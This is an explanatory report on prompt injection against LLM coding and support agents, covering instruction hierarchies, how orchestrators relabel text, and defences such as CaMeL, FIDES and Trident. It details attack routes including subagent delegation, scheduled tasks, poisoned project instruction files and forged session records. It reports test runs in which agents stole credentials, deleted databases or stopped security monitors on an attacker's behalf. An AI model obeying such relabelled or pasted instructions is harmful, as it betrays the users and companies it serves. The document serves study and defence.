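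### What repeated attempts do to a small number

A stranger can send the retailer a hundred tickets instead of one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Anthropic's rate of 0.1% per attempt for Opus 4.7, the chance over 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, compared with the 5–6% Anthropic reports.

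The figures are too coarse to support conclusions from the gap, such as that the attackers learned nothing from their failures. Rounding alone could explain the whole difference, because "roughly 0.1%" could be a rounded 0.055%, and that rate would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

Some scenarios may be much easier to attack than others, which always brings the result below the formula's prediction, while attackers may learn from each failure, which raises it. For example, if one scenario in twenty gives way 2% of the time and the rest never do, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. But 100 attempts at each scenario will break only about 4.3% of them, because most attempts are spent on scenarios that can't be broken. A figure of 5–6% is therefore compatible with no learning, or with a good deal of learning offset by the variation between scenarios.

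In the Opus 4.6 test the gap is too big for rounding. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed almost without exception, yet the reported rate was 78.6%. Apparently about a fifth of the cases held out against everything, while others gave way quickly. The human red-teaming of GPT-5-Mini-R points the same way. Guo and colleagues give a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, which over 52 attempts would come to about 19%, and the workers broke 11.7% of tasks. (This is only a rough check, because the number of attempts varied between tasks.)

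The retailer can't tell from an average which kind of scenario its own support desk is. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent to try to extract a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, even though the agent ran on Opus 4.6, the same model that failed so often on the graphical interface. Willison takes the result as a sign that the providers' training is working, which seems right. But the agent's owner had also written explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of an email, so the attacks conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, and hierarchy training prepares a model for that kind of conflict. The retailer could easily write similar rules, but it should be slower to draw confidence from the result, since 6,000 failed attempts by volunteers against one setup are weak evidence of how a skilled attacker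 would fare against another.

### When there are more sources than roles

Some of the strongest evidence against role labels is now old. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of simple, conflicting instructions, such as writing in English and writing in French, with one in the system message and the other in the user message. The models followed the system message only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average, although they followed the same instructions 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing conflicted. Explicitly telling the models to always follow the system instruction helped, but the best result was only 63.8%.

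The percentages in *Control Illusion* shouldn't be quoted as a description of current models. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference but tested 2024 models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation. It also counted replies that satisfied neither instruction as failures, such as those answering in both languages. Newer models do much better on comparable conflicts. Even before its extra training, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.84 on OpenAI's own test of conflicts between system and user messages.

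Geng and colleagues also found that framing an instruction as coming from an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than the role labels did, and this finding may have held up better. They suggest that models learn these social cues from ordinary text, before any training on roles. This fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that writing style can outweigh a label, and it would explain why an attacker might prefer sounding like a manager to forging a system message.

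A newer problem is that agents receive input from more kinds of sources than there are labels. In the retailer's agent, a reply from the warehouse system, a note from a manager and a ticket from a stranger can all arrive as tool results, so the hierarchy gives them the same priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a privilege number to each instruction, so that one message can contain instructions of several ranks. A sentence at the start of the prompt explains which number takes priority.

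Zhang and colleagues tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. Half were small programming problems with conflicting style requirements, such as how to indent the code, and the rest came from the instructions of 46 real agents. The best models got fewer than half right, with GPT-5.4 scoring about 40%. Accuracy fell as the number of levels rose. Changing only the format of the privilege numbers lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

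The scoring is strict because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and the programming tasks have six of these on average. A model that followed each one 86% of the time would pass about 40% of such tasks, even if its code always worked. None of the conflicts involve an attempt to deceive the model, so the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to attack. It does show that success with two or three ranks doesn't necessarily extend to twelve.

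The proposal also shifts work to the orchestrator. Zhang and colleagues assume that the privilege numbers are correct, and suggest that the orchestrator assign them based on each instruction's source, under rules that the model's or application's developer sets. The provider could train a model to respect a dozen levels, but it couldn't know that the warehouse system should get a 2 and the ticket a 12. Since the numbers are ordinary text in the prompt, the orchestrator would also have to stop strangers from writing their own. Existing labels already depend on the orchestrator in this way.

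### When the user passes on the attack

Correct labels also don't guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful instruction. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee an ordinary-looking request with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of them.

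The text was correctly labelled as the user's, because the employee was the user and had submitted it. A user's request outranks anything in a web page or file, and as far as the model could tell, no higher-ranked instruction conflicted with it. The model was therefore right to obey under the rule that Guo and colleagues set out. Anthropic says that its model-level defences are based on what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

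The exercise tested only one prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not an estimate of how often phishing works. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.1% for Opus 4.7, which came from a different test. But it suggests that as models get better at ignoring instructions in tool results, attackers will turn to persuading people to paste the instructions in themselves. For example, an attacker could send the retailer's staff a "template for clearing the ticket backlog" that includes a request for order histories. If an employee pasted it in, the request would carry that employee's authority.

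A higher-ranked instruction never to read credentials would at least give the model a conflict to resolve. But it would also hinder developers who ask a coding agent to deploy software, because deployment may require those credentials. The instruction would have to allow some purposes and forbid others, and the attacker had disguised the purpose. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop this attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

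After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the attacker's prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. The prompt had ranked as a user request when it was pasted into Claude Code, but an agent that fetched the thread through a tool would receive it as a tool result.

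## How orchestrators assign roles to text, and how origins get lost

The orchestrator assigns a role to each piece of text at every model call, so the prompt in that Slack thread could change rank even if its wording stayed the same. Providers train models to respect these roles, but the orchestrator's programmers decide which role a stranger's text gets. They usually base this on where the software keeps the text, such as in a settings file or a task for a subagent. The location is often a good guide to who wrote the text, but attackers can exploit the cases where it isn't.

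### Assembling one request

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent handled context assembly in January. Before the first call of a session, Codex prepares:

1. General instructions, either from a file the user has chosen or from one that comes with Codex for that model.
2. A list of tools, including any that the user has connected through MCP.
3. A developer message that describes the sandbox and when to ask for permission.
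4. A second developer message, if the user has written one in the settings.
5. A user message with standing instructions that Codex gathers from several sources.
6. A user message that gives the current folder and the type of command shell.
7. A user message with the request itself.

OpenAI's server puts its own system message first, then the tools, the general instructions and the messages. The last three items all carry the user label, although the person at the keyboard has just typed only one of them.

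Codex sends the whole list again after each tool call, so a wrong label goes back to the model every time. In a long session, Codex eventually has to replace the list with a shorter one. Early versions used a summary that the model wrote, while newer versions use an encrypted item from OpenAI's server. If a summary merges the user's request with claims from a web page, no label separates them afterwards.

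### Where each format puts tool results

An orchestrator can use only the labels that the provider's API offers. He and colleagues compare four request formats from three providers:

| Format | Above the user | User | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | System and developer messages | User messages | Separate tool messages |
| OpenAI Responses | System and developer messages | User messages | Separate function-output items |
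| Anthropic Messages | System instructions | Ordinary content in user messages | Marked blocks inside user messages |
| Google Gemini Interactions | System instruction | User input | Separate function-result items |

Unlike other formats, Anthropic's has the orchestrator return a tool's output in a "user" message, inside a "tool_result" block, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. He et al. count that block as tool-level text despite the message's "user" role, which seems right because the model can still learn from the block's type.

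The arrangement does make it easier to mistake a stranger's ticket for an employee's request. Code that looks only at the role field can't tell the two apart. If the code also copies the ticket into an ordinary text block, perhaps because an earlier step kept only the text, the ticket becomes part of what the user said. In OpenAI's and Google's formats, the programmer would have to choose the wrong type of message or item to get the same result.

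### One file, several ranks

Many coding agents look in a project for a file of standing instructions, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. He et al. inspected requests, session records and source code to see what rank each orchestrator gives this file. Codex loads AGENTS.md at user level, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md and Gemini CLI with GEMINI.md. Kimi and OpenCode place AGENTS.md above the user, and Qwen Code does the same with QWEN.md. So whoever writes a project's AGENTS.md gets the user's authority when a colleague opens the project in Codex, and more than that in OpenCode.

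A company may want its project rules to bind every employee who uses the agent, whereas a developer who has just downloaded a stranger's project would not want to be bound by its rules. The orchestrator can't distinguish these situations by filename.

Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message after the system prompt, with no guarantee that the model will follow it strictly. If a personal rule conflicts with a project rule, the model may follow either one. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* lists seven ways to give the product instructions, some of which reach the system prompt. OpenCode also accepts web addresses as sources of instructions. If it ranks those pages as it ranks AGENTS.md, anyone who can edit one can write instructions that outrank the user's.

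Nous Research's *Context files* describes how Hermes, another orchestrator, scans project files for signs of injection before loading them. The scanner looks for known patterns, such as attempts to override earlier instructions, so it can miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. It also can't determine whether an ordinary instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

### How text gains rank

He and colleagues reduce the various formats to three levels:

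tool < user < system-effective

"System-effective" covers anything placed above an ordinary user message, whether or not it is part of the main system prompt. For a piece of text c, P(c) is its origin level, meaning the level at which it first enters the agent. Each later assembly k gives the text a level of its own, Pₕₐᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾(c), where "har" stands for harness. The fault, which He and colleagues call instruction privilege escalation, occurs when

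Pₕₐᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾(c) > P(c)

The definition is narrow because P(c) records how the text came in, not who wrote it. The phishing prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted into Claude Code started at user level and stayed there. A stranger's AGENTS.md starts above user level in Kimi. Neither counts as an escalation, although both give an outsider's words authority that nobody meant to give them. The definition also includes a lot of harmless work. If an agent reads an error message and asks a subagent to fix the error, some tool-level text has gained rank, but the user probably wants that.

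Several ordinary features can raise the level:

- Delegation. The main agent writes a task for a subagent, and the orchestrator presents it as a user message, even if its content came from a file.
- Stored goals. The orchestrator keeps a goal and sends it back as a user message each time the agent stops before finishing. If the agent took the goal from a web page, the page's words now return as the user's.
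- Scheduled tasks. The agent saves a prompt for later, and the orchestrator delivers it as a user message at the chosen time. He and colleagues point out that the delay makes the source harder to trace.
- Installed skills. A skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of work. The orchestrator loads its short description above the user level and its main text at user level when the agent uses it.
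- Custom subagents. These have a system prompt of their own, which the orchestrator reads from a file. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they can ask Claude to write that file and then review it themselves.

A delegated task carries the user label partly because a subagent has to take instructions from somewhere. If the whole task arrived as a tool result, a well-trained model would have no reason to carry it out. But the orchestrator applies this one label to the entire message, so it also marks as instructions whatever the main agent copied from elsewhere.

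Some products restrict who can use these features. He et al. found that only the user can set a stored goal in Qwen Code, so text in a file can't cause the agent to create one. But the agent can still schedule tasks, and that route worked in their tests.

### What happened when text changed rank

He and colleagues tested six coding orchestrators, mostly with a model from the same company. In each test, the agent had to set up and start a small to-do application from a project in which an attacker controlled some files. The attacker had 13 goals, such as stealing a service key, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor or opening the machine to remote commands. All the attacker's text first entered at tool level, and the harmful code was plain Python that the model could read.

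For comparison, the researchers first tried three published attack methods that leave the text at tool level. They allowed up to 10 attempts per goal, both for these methods and for the attack that changes the text's rank through delegation. In the runs below, the orchestrator carried out the model's tool calls without further review. The second column gives the result for the most successful of the three tool-level methods.

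| Orchestrator and model | Goals reached, text at tool level | Goals reached, text relabelled | Success per attempt, relabelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
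| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The ordinary attacks succeeded in 16 of 234 combinations of method, goal and orchestrator, and 14 of those were on Gemini CLI. The last column counts every attempt, including those in which the text was never given a higher-priority role. Once the text had that role, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on all six orchestrators. On Claude Code, it took about 41 attempts to achieve all 13 goals, and apparently every failure came before the text's role changed. Opus 4.8 was fairly good at not passing on the attacker's task, but a subagent that received the task as a user message carried it out every time.

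Stored goals and scheduled tasks gave the same result, with all 13 goals reached in each of the four combinations tested. Three products offer automatic permission reviewers to approve actions, but these did not prevent any of the 13 goals.

### What the contrast proves

A subagent that obeys text falsely labeled as the user's is doing what its provider trained it to do. Codex shows this most clearly, since GPT-5.5 resisted every ordinary attack but failed on every attempt once the text could change rank. More training of the same kind would not obviously help, and might hurt if it made the model more deferential to labels the orchestrator got wrong.

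It is less clear from the experiment how much of the effect comes from the label itself. In one comparison on Codex, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a request to start a server with a backdoor, inspected the server and refused. When a subagent running the same model received the request as a user message, it started the server. But the subagent's context also lacked the file and the main agent's inspection of the server. He et al. report no run in which a subagent received the same short request under a tool label, so the missing context may explain part of the difference. Delegation both changes the label and removes the context, so the distinction hardly matters to a platform's engineers, but anyone hoping to stop the attack by changing the label alone needs to know how much the label contributes.

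A model can still refuse harmful instructions that have been given a high rank. In another test, the researchers placed openly harmful instructions in a custom subagent's system prompt. Claude Code refused all 13, while the other orchestrators carried out between 7 and 13. When the instructions only referred to harmful code stored elsewhere, the attack reached all 13 goals on every orchestrator. A provider can therefore stop some mislabelled attacks by training the model to assess the action, but only if the model can see what the action does.

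The study also covers only coding agents in one kind of task. Each orchestrator ran with a single model, so the differences in the table could come from the orchestrator or the model. The researchers adapted their own attack to the products, while the three comparison methods came from earlier papers. The percentages come from few attempts. Codex's 100% is 13 successes out of 13, which would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 80%. These limits don't undermine the main finding, which depends only on the path existing, but the retailer shouldn't treat 31.7% as the risk to its own support desk.

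### Later tests and known safeguards

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 already have successors, and the orchestrators change every few weeks. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in October, all running gpt-6.1-sol.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a user resumes a saved session. When the session file contained a false record in the correct format, all three orchestrators loaded it as a user message in each of their eight runs. They ignored records in the wrong format. The orchestrators evidently checked a record's format but not its origin. An attacker needs write access to the user's files to exploit this, so Li and colleagues don't regard it as an exploit by itself. But the agent often has that access. With permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex could both rewrite their own transcripts.

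Li and colleagues notified the vendors. They did not repeat the delegation attack, so their results don't show whether anyone has fixed it since August. But they found that the newer versions still turned some stored text into user messages without verifying its source.

Anthropic had recognised the delegation problem before He and colleagues published. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that delegated tasks "look fully authorized" inside the subagent, so Anthropic added a check at delegation, when the software can still identify the task as the agent's own choice. A second check reviews the subagent's actions before its results go back. If it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still delivers them. Both checks rely on another model's judgement, so they reduce the problem but don't correct the label.

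### Trust gained through reports and memory

Anthropic warns that text can also gain trust when a subagent returns it to the main agent. However, a subagent can protect the main agent from an untrusted page by returning only structured facts.

In principle, the main agent could use a label to tell who wrote a subagent's report. Li and colleagues tested three products by having a subagent put a false sender's name in its own output. Claude Code rewrote the false label and indented the report, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a structured format, so neither let the false name pass as real. Codex inserted the report unchanged beneath a plain-text label, so the false name looked just like a true one. The other two vendors prevented this with a few lines of ordinary code, which suggests that Codex's vendor could too. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the false name changed what the main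 agent did.

Memory files carry the problem into later sessions. By default, Claude Code keeps the model's own notes in local sessions, and it loads up to 200 lines of them at the start of each conversation. Li and colleagues found that text an agent wrote to a project or user memory file came back in the next session on all three orchestrators. Text in the user memory file came back in every project. Deleting the file didn't fully remove the text, because a copy remained in the session transcript. If an agent has copied a stranger's sentence into a memory file, the next session has no record that it came from a stranger.

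Meanwhile, the user's real instructions can disappear. According to Kilo Code's *Orchestrator Mode*, a subtask in that coding tool gets only what the parent task writes for it and returns only a final summary. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes an agent that had to copy the user's instructions into each subagent's prompt. The user had told it to copy them word for word, but after several delegations two of the instructions were missing or badly garbled. The paper's remedy is to store the user's prompt where subagents can read it directly. Without something like this, a subagent can receive the attacker's full request without the user's restriction.

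Limiting a subagent's tools reduces the damage an injection can do, but it doesn't restore the text's lost origin. *Metis* (2026), a design for running software agents, gives each subagent a restricted set of tools, which is meant to keep delegation from adding authority. *Metis* acknowledges that untrusted content can still pass from a parent's tool result into a subagent's prompt, or come back and influence a later write. The system records these transfers, but that doesn't prevent the injection.

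### Swapping the model

Orchestration platforms often let customers choose among models, and a retailer may switch to save money. Bolin says Codex can use any server that supports OpenAI's Responses format, and that a server run by someone else may assemble the prompt differently. Switching can therefore change the input the model receives without any change to the platform's code.

Translation between formats is harder. OpenAI has a developer role between system and user, and the Anthropic and Google formats that He et al. describe have no equivalent. If the platform puts the retailer's support rules in a developer message and the retailer then switches to Claude, the platform has to move those rules into either the system instructions or a user message. In a user message, the rules rank no higher than an employee's request. Moving them into the system instructions gives them the same rank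 as the platform's own instructions, which may leave the model without a clear priority between the two.

Models also differ in how they treat the same role labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that providers fix the labels during training, usually with fewer than five levels. Anthropic describes its ordering as non-strict, so a Claude model may weigh conflicting instructions against each other where an OpenAI model would follow the higher-ranked one. An orchestrator can therefore translate the message fields correctly and still get a different decision from each model.

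In the October tests, gpt-6.1-sol behaved differently in each of the three orchestrators. It contacted an internal network address in all five runs in Codex and in one run in Gemini CLI, and it never tried to in Claude Code. Li and colleagues suspect that the system prompts and the choice of tools explain the difference, but they didn't separate the causes. This was a test of network access, not instruction priority, but it is still a good reason for the retailer to test the combination of model and orchestrator it will run, and to test again after changing either.

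### The ticket, summarised

Suppose the retailer's main agent reads the stranger's ticket and passes the case to a subagent that handles late parcels. The line about other customers' order histories reaches the main agent as a tool result, so P(c) = tool. The main agent then writes in its summary that the parcel is late and that the order histories should go to the outside address. The orchestrator delivers the summary to the subagent as a user message, so the line now has the rank of a request from the retailer's employee.

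The main agent may have passed the request on without intending to obey it, since an accurate summary of a complaint includes what the customer asked for. A well-trained model might leave the request out or flag it as suspicious, which would be the provider's best chance to stop the attack. Once the request is passed on, the subagent sees only a user asking for order histories. If the retailer's customer privacy rule was in the main agent's instructions and the main agent didn't copy it, the subagent has no higher-ranked instruction that forbids the request.

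The platform could have the main agent pass on the ticket's number instead of a summary. The subagent would then fetch the ticket itself, and the stranger's line would arrive as a tool result again. But if the main agent also schedules a follow-up for Friday and includes its summary, the line will reappear on Friday as a user message, possibly after the employee has closed the ticket. Only the orchestrator will have handled both the ticket and the resulting message. The provider will receive a correctly formatted user message, and the retailer's log may record it as an ordinary request from its own staff.

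## Orchestrator designs that keep instructions and data apart

Ranking instructions can't help much when the stranger's ticket reaches the model under the wrong label, so several research groups have designed orchestrators that don't rely on ranking. A model still reads the ticket, but ordinary code limits what can happen as a result. In tests, these designs stop nearly every attack but also leave many legitimate tasks unfinished, especially when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads.

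### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into a planner model, which receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text, and a reader model, which processes that text but has no tools. When the reader summarises an email, the orchestrator stores the summary under a name such as "email-summary-1" and gives the planner only the name. The planner can use that name to have the orchestrator show the summary to the user.

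With this split, the retailer's reader might still follow the request for order histories, but it could only write a bad summary.

The split protects the agent's choice of steps, but not the values used in those steps. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on this flaw in Willison's own design. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner sets out the steps and leaves the reader to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the document there while still following the steps the user asked for.

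### CaMeL: the request becomes a program

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. As Willison describes it, the system works in four steps:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no outside text at this point.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires understanding free text, the interpreter calls the reader, which has to answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
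3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address that the reader found in an email still counts as coming from that email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tagged arguments against a policy. The policy for sending email might allow known addresses and ask the user about any other.

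Suppose the retailer's employee asks a CaMeL agent to work through the open tickets. The planner might write a program that fetches the tickets and, for each one, has the reader choose a category from a list and extract an order number. If the ticket is about a late parcel, the program looks up the order, has the reader draft a reply and sends it to the ticket's author. The stranger's extra line can't add a step, because the planner finished the program before the interpreter fetched the ticket.

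The line can still affect what the reader returns. It might lead the reader to return another customer's order number, and the program would then look up that order and send its details to the stranger. To prevent this, the tag on each order has to list who may read it, and the reply policy has to require that the recipient is on that list. CaMeL can enforce both, but someone at the retailer has to supply them. The CaMeL paper lists the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation, along with the risk that users who see too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything.

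*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun with its policy checks turned off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on one model. In two other cases, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. This gave whoever wrote the file control of the tools, which the split was supposed to prevent. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent also completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

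Writing the program first has other drawbacks. The planner needs a description of each tool's output, because it writes the code that handles the output before any tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add this information to every tool description, a modest, one-time job. Planning for everything that might happen is harder. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for the office tasks on which researchers usually test CaMeL.

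Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that the approach assumes tools with meaningful functions. A retailer can write a sensible rule for "issue refund" but not for "click at this position", so an old warehouse system without an API would be a poor fit.

The retailer may also like that the planner's provider sees only the employee's request, never the customers' messages. The reader's task is simpler, so a smaller model on the retailer's own machines could do it.

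### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and follows the labels wherever the data goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which says whether an outsider could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which says who may read it. When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine:

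- The result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Anna and the staff may read Anna's order, and Ben and the staff may read Ben's, then only the staff may read a message based on both orders.

The integrity rule comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model. In its strict form, a program may not read data less trusted than itself. A variant called the low-water mark lets the program read such data but lowers the program's trust level to match, so its output is only as trusted as its least trusted input. A support agent has to read tickets from strangers, so it can use only the variant.

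FIDES applies the labels inside the usual agent loop. The user's request starts as trusted. The orchestrator gives each model reply the combined label of everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell which parts influenced the reply. If the reply proposes a tool call, a policy engine checks the labels before the orchestrator runs the tool. The tool's result takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

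Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Under this policy, an agent that has read the stranger's ticket can't send anything, however convincing the ticket was. This also blocks legitimate messages, such as an apology to the stranger for the late parcel. The second policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. This limits what data an attacker can extract, but an injection can still steer the agent.

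### How labels spread

Computer scientists call this problem label creep, and it predates AI agents. Under a secrecy rule from 1969, an unclassified dictionary became confidential if a user consulted it while writing a confidential document. If the next user consulted it for a secret report, it became secret.

*APPA* (2026) proves that something similar happens to agents. If L is the agent's current label and D is the label of newly read data, the new label is L ∧ D, which keeps only the readers allowed by both and the lower of the two trust levels. The label can therefore never rise, and it stops falling only when new data can't remove any more readers or lower the trust level further.

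Costa and colleagues tested the policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. With the policies on, completion fell to 37.5% for banking and 20.0% for Slack.

FIDES recovers some of this loss by hiding data from the planner, as Willison's design does, but only when reading the data would lower the planner's label. The planner could receive a ticket's reference number while the ticket's text stayed in a variable. If the plan depended on the ticket's subject, the planner could query the reader for a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. A policy can accept such an answer even from an untrusted source, since a yes or no can hardly carry an injection. The version Costa and colleagues tested hid data and used the reader, but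 didn't restrict the reader's answers in this way. With the policies on, it completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks.

Even a yes-or-no answer lets a stranger choose among the paths that the policy permits. *SPA* (2026) is stricter and makes every step inside a loop inherit the label of the list it loops over. If the ticket queue counts as untrusted because anyone can add to it, so does every action the agent takes while working through the queue. FIDES doesn't track this kind of influence. Costa and colleagues concede that an observer could learn a little from which tools the agent calls, and argue that preventing this completely would block too much.

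*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a main agent delegate work on untrusted data to subagents. The subagents can read the data and still call tools, within the limits of their lowered label. They return their results in a labelled package that the main agent doesn't open, so the main agent keeps its own label. The design also keeps track of where text came from when it passes between agents, information that ordinary orchestrators lose when they assemble a subagent's context.

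Other remedies remove labels that seem unnecessary. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call. On one small model, it removed half of the surplus labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. *APPA* lets approved functions raise a label, but a function that raises it too far can let through a call that the original label would have blocked. Rearranging the agents and tools also helps, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found in simulations that this cannot fully prevent the loss. Eventually, someone has to allow the agent to act on certain untrusted data.

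### Trident: a third model writes the rules

*Trident* (November 2026) is designed for tasks in which outside text legitimately determines the next step. In its main example, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to pay the invoice and take care of the other requests. CaMeL can't write a program for this, because the steps are in the email.

Trident uses a planner, a reader and a third model that writes the security policy. This model receives the user's request, the list of tools and a root policy written by the company's administrator. It never receives tool results or the planner's proposals, so an attacker cannot manipulate it into granting a permission. A reference monitor in ordinary code checks the output of all three models.

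Trident uses templates for permissions that depend on details that arrive later. One template allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account taken from the company's vendor records. The email can determine which vendor on file the agent pays, but it can't supply an account number. The amount comes from the email, so the template caps it.

The planner gets information about the email by sending the reader questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The monitor counts each answer against a budget of β bits. An answer chosen from k options uses log₂ k bits, so a question with eight possible answers uses three. A second budget of σ bits covers what the planner learns from whether calls succeed or fail. An attacker can then produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions. The researchers proved this bound and checked it with the Lean proof assistant.

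The bound still leaves an attacker many options. In the paper's harder benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow almost 17 million sequences, and an attacker needs only one harmful sequence that the policy permits. The researchers set the budgets too high to matter in their main tests and credit the results to the hidden text, the policies and user approvals.

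If the retailer's root policy allowed lookups only for the ticket author's own orders, Trident would refuse the request for other customers' histories without asking the employee. It could also handle a ticket that turned out to need both a refund and a corrected address. If a call satisfies the root policy but exceeds the task's rules, Trident asks the user.

### What the protection costs

The Trident researchers compared the designs on AgentDojo and on their own benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the text containing the injection also determines part of the plan. The table gives their results with GPT-4.1. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal was met. For the two rows with approvals, the researchers tested the worst case by granting every request, including the attacker's.

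| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | AgentDojo attack success | Cost per AgentDojo run | ReplanInject tasks completed, under attack | ReplanInject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | 1.2 cents | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0% | 3.4 cents | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.1% | 2.5 cents | 5.1% | 0.1% |
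| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 46.0% | 3.1% | 2.6 cents | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident with approvals | 68.0% | 64.0% | 0.1% | 11.9 cents | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals are almost perfectly secure on ReplanInject but complete very few of its tasks. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, the policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the reader failed to extract what the program needed. ReplanInject is a hard test for them because its designers chose tasks that nobody can plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark of changing tasks, also found that defences that did well on AgentDojo completed far fewer tasks on the new benchmark.

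A support desk probably falls between the two benchmarks, since most tickets belong to a few familiar types. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The retailer's agent doesn't need that ability, so it loses less under these designs than a general-purpose assistant would.

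The security results are more consistent across studies than the completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) also found no successful attacks on CaMeL in 629 attempts, but CaMeL completed only 29.9% of tasks there when no attack was present. FIDES completed more in its own paper, averaging about half the tasks across the four environments with GPT-4o. Successful injections in that paper fell from 152 for an undefended agent to none with policies on, excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security with no loss of utility, so the trade-off between security and utility may not be inevitable.

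However, the labels in the FIDES test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the defence started with a complete list of the places an attacker could write. A retailer would have to compile that list itself.

Better models also change the comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the undefended agent resisted every AgentDojo attack and completed 86.6% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 79.4% for Trident and 46.4% for CaMeL. On that benchmark, the defences reduced task completion without improving security. The Trident researchers avoided the newest models because those models already resist the usual attacks. But 12.9% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded against the undefended Sonnet 4.5, so a good AgentDojo score is weak evidence of safety elsewhere. A deterministic check has the advantage that it should also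 hold against attacks not yet in any benchmark.

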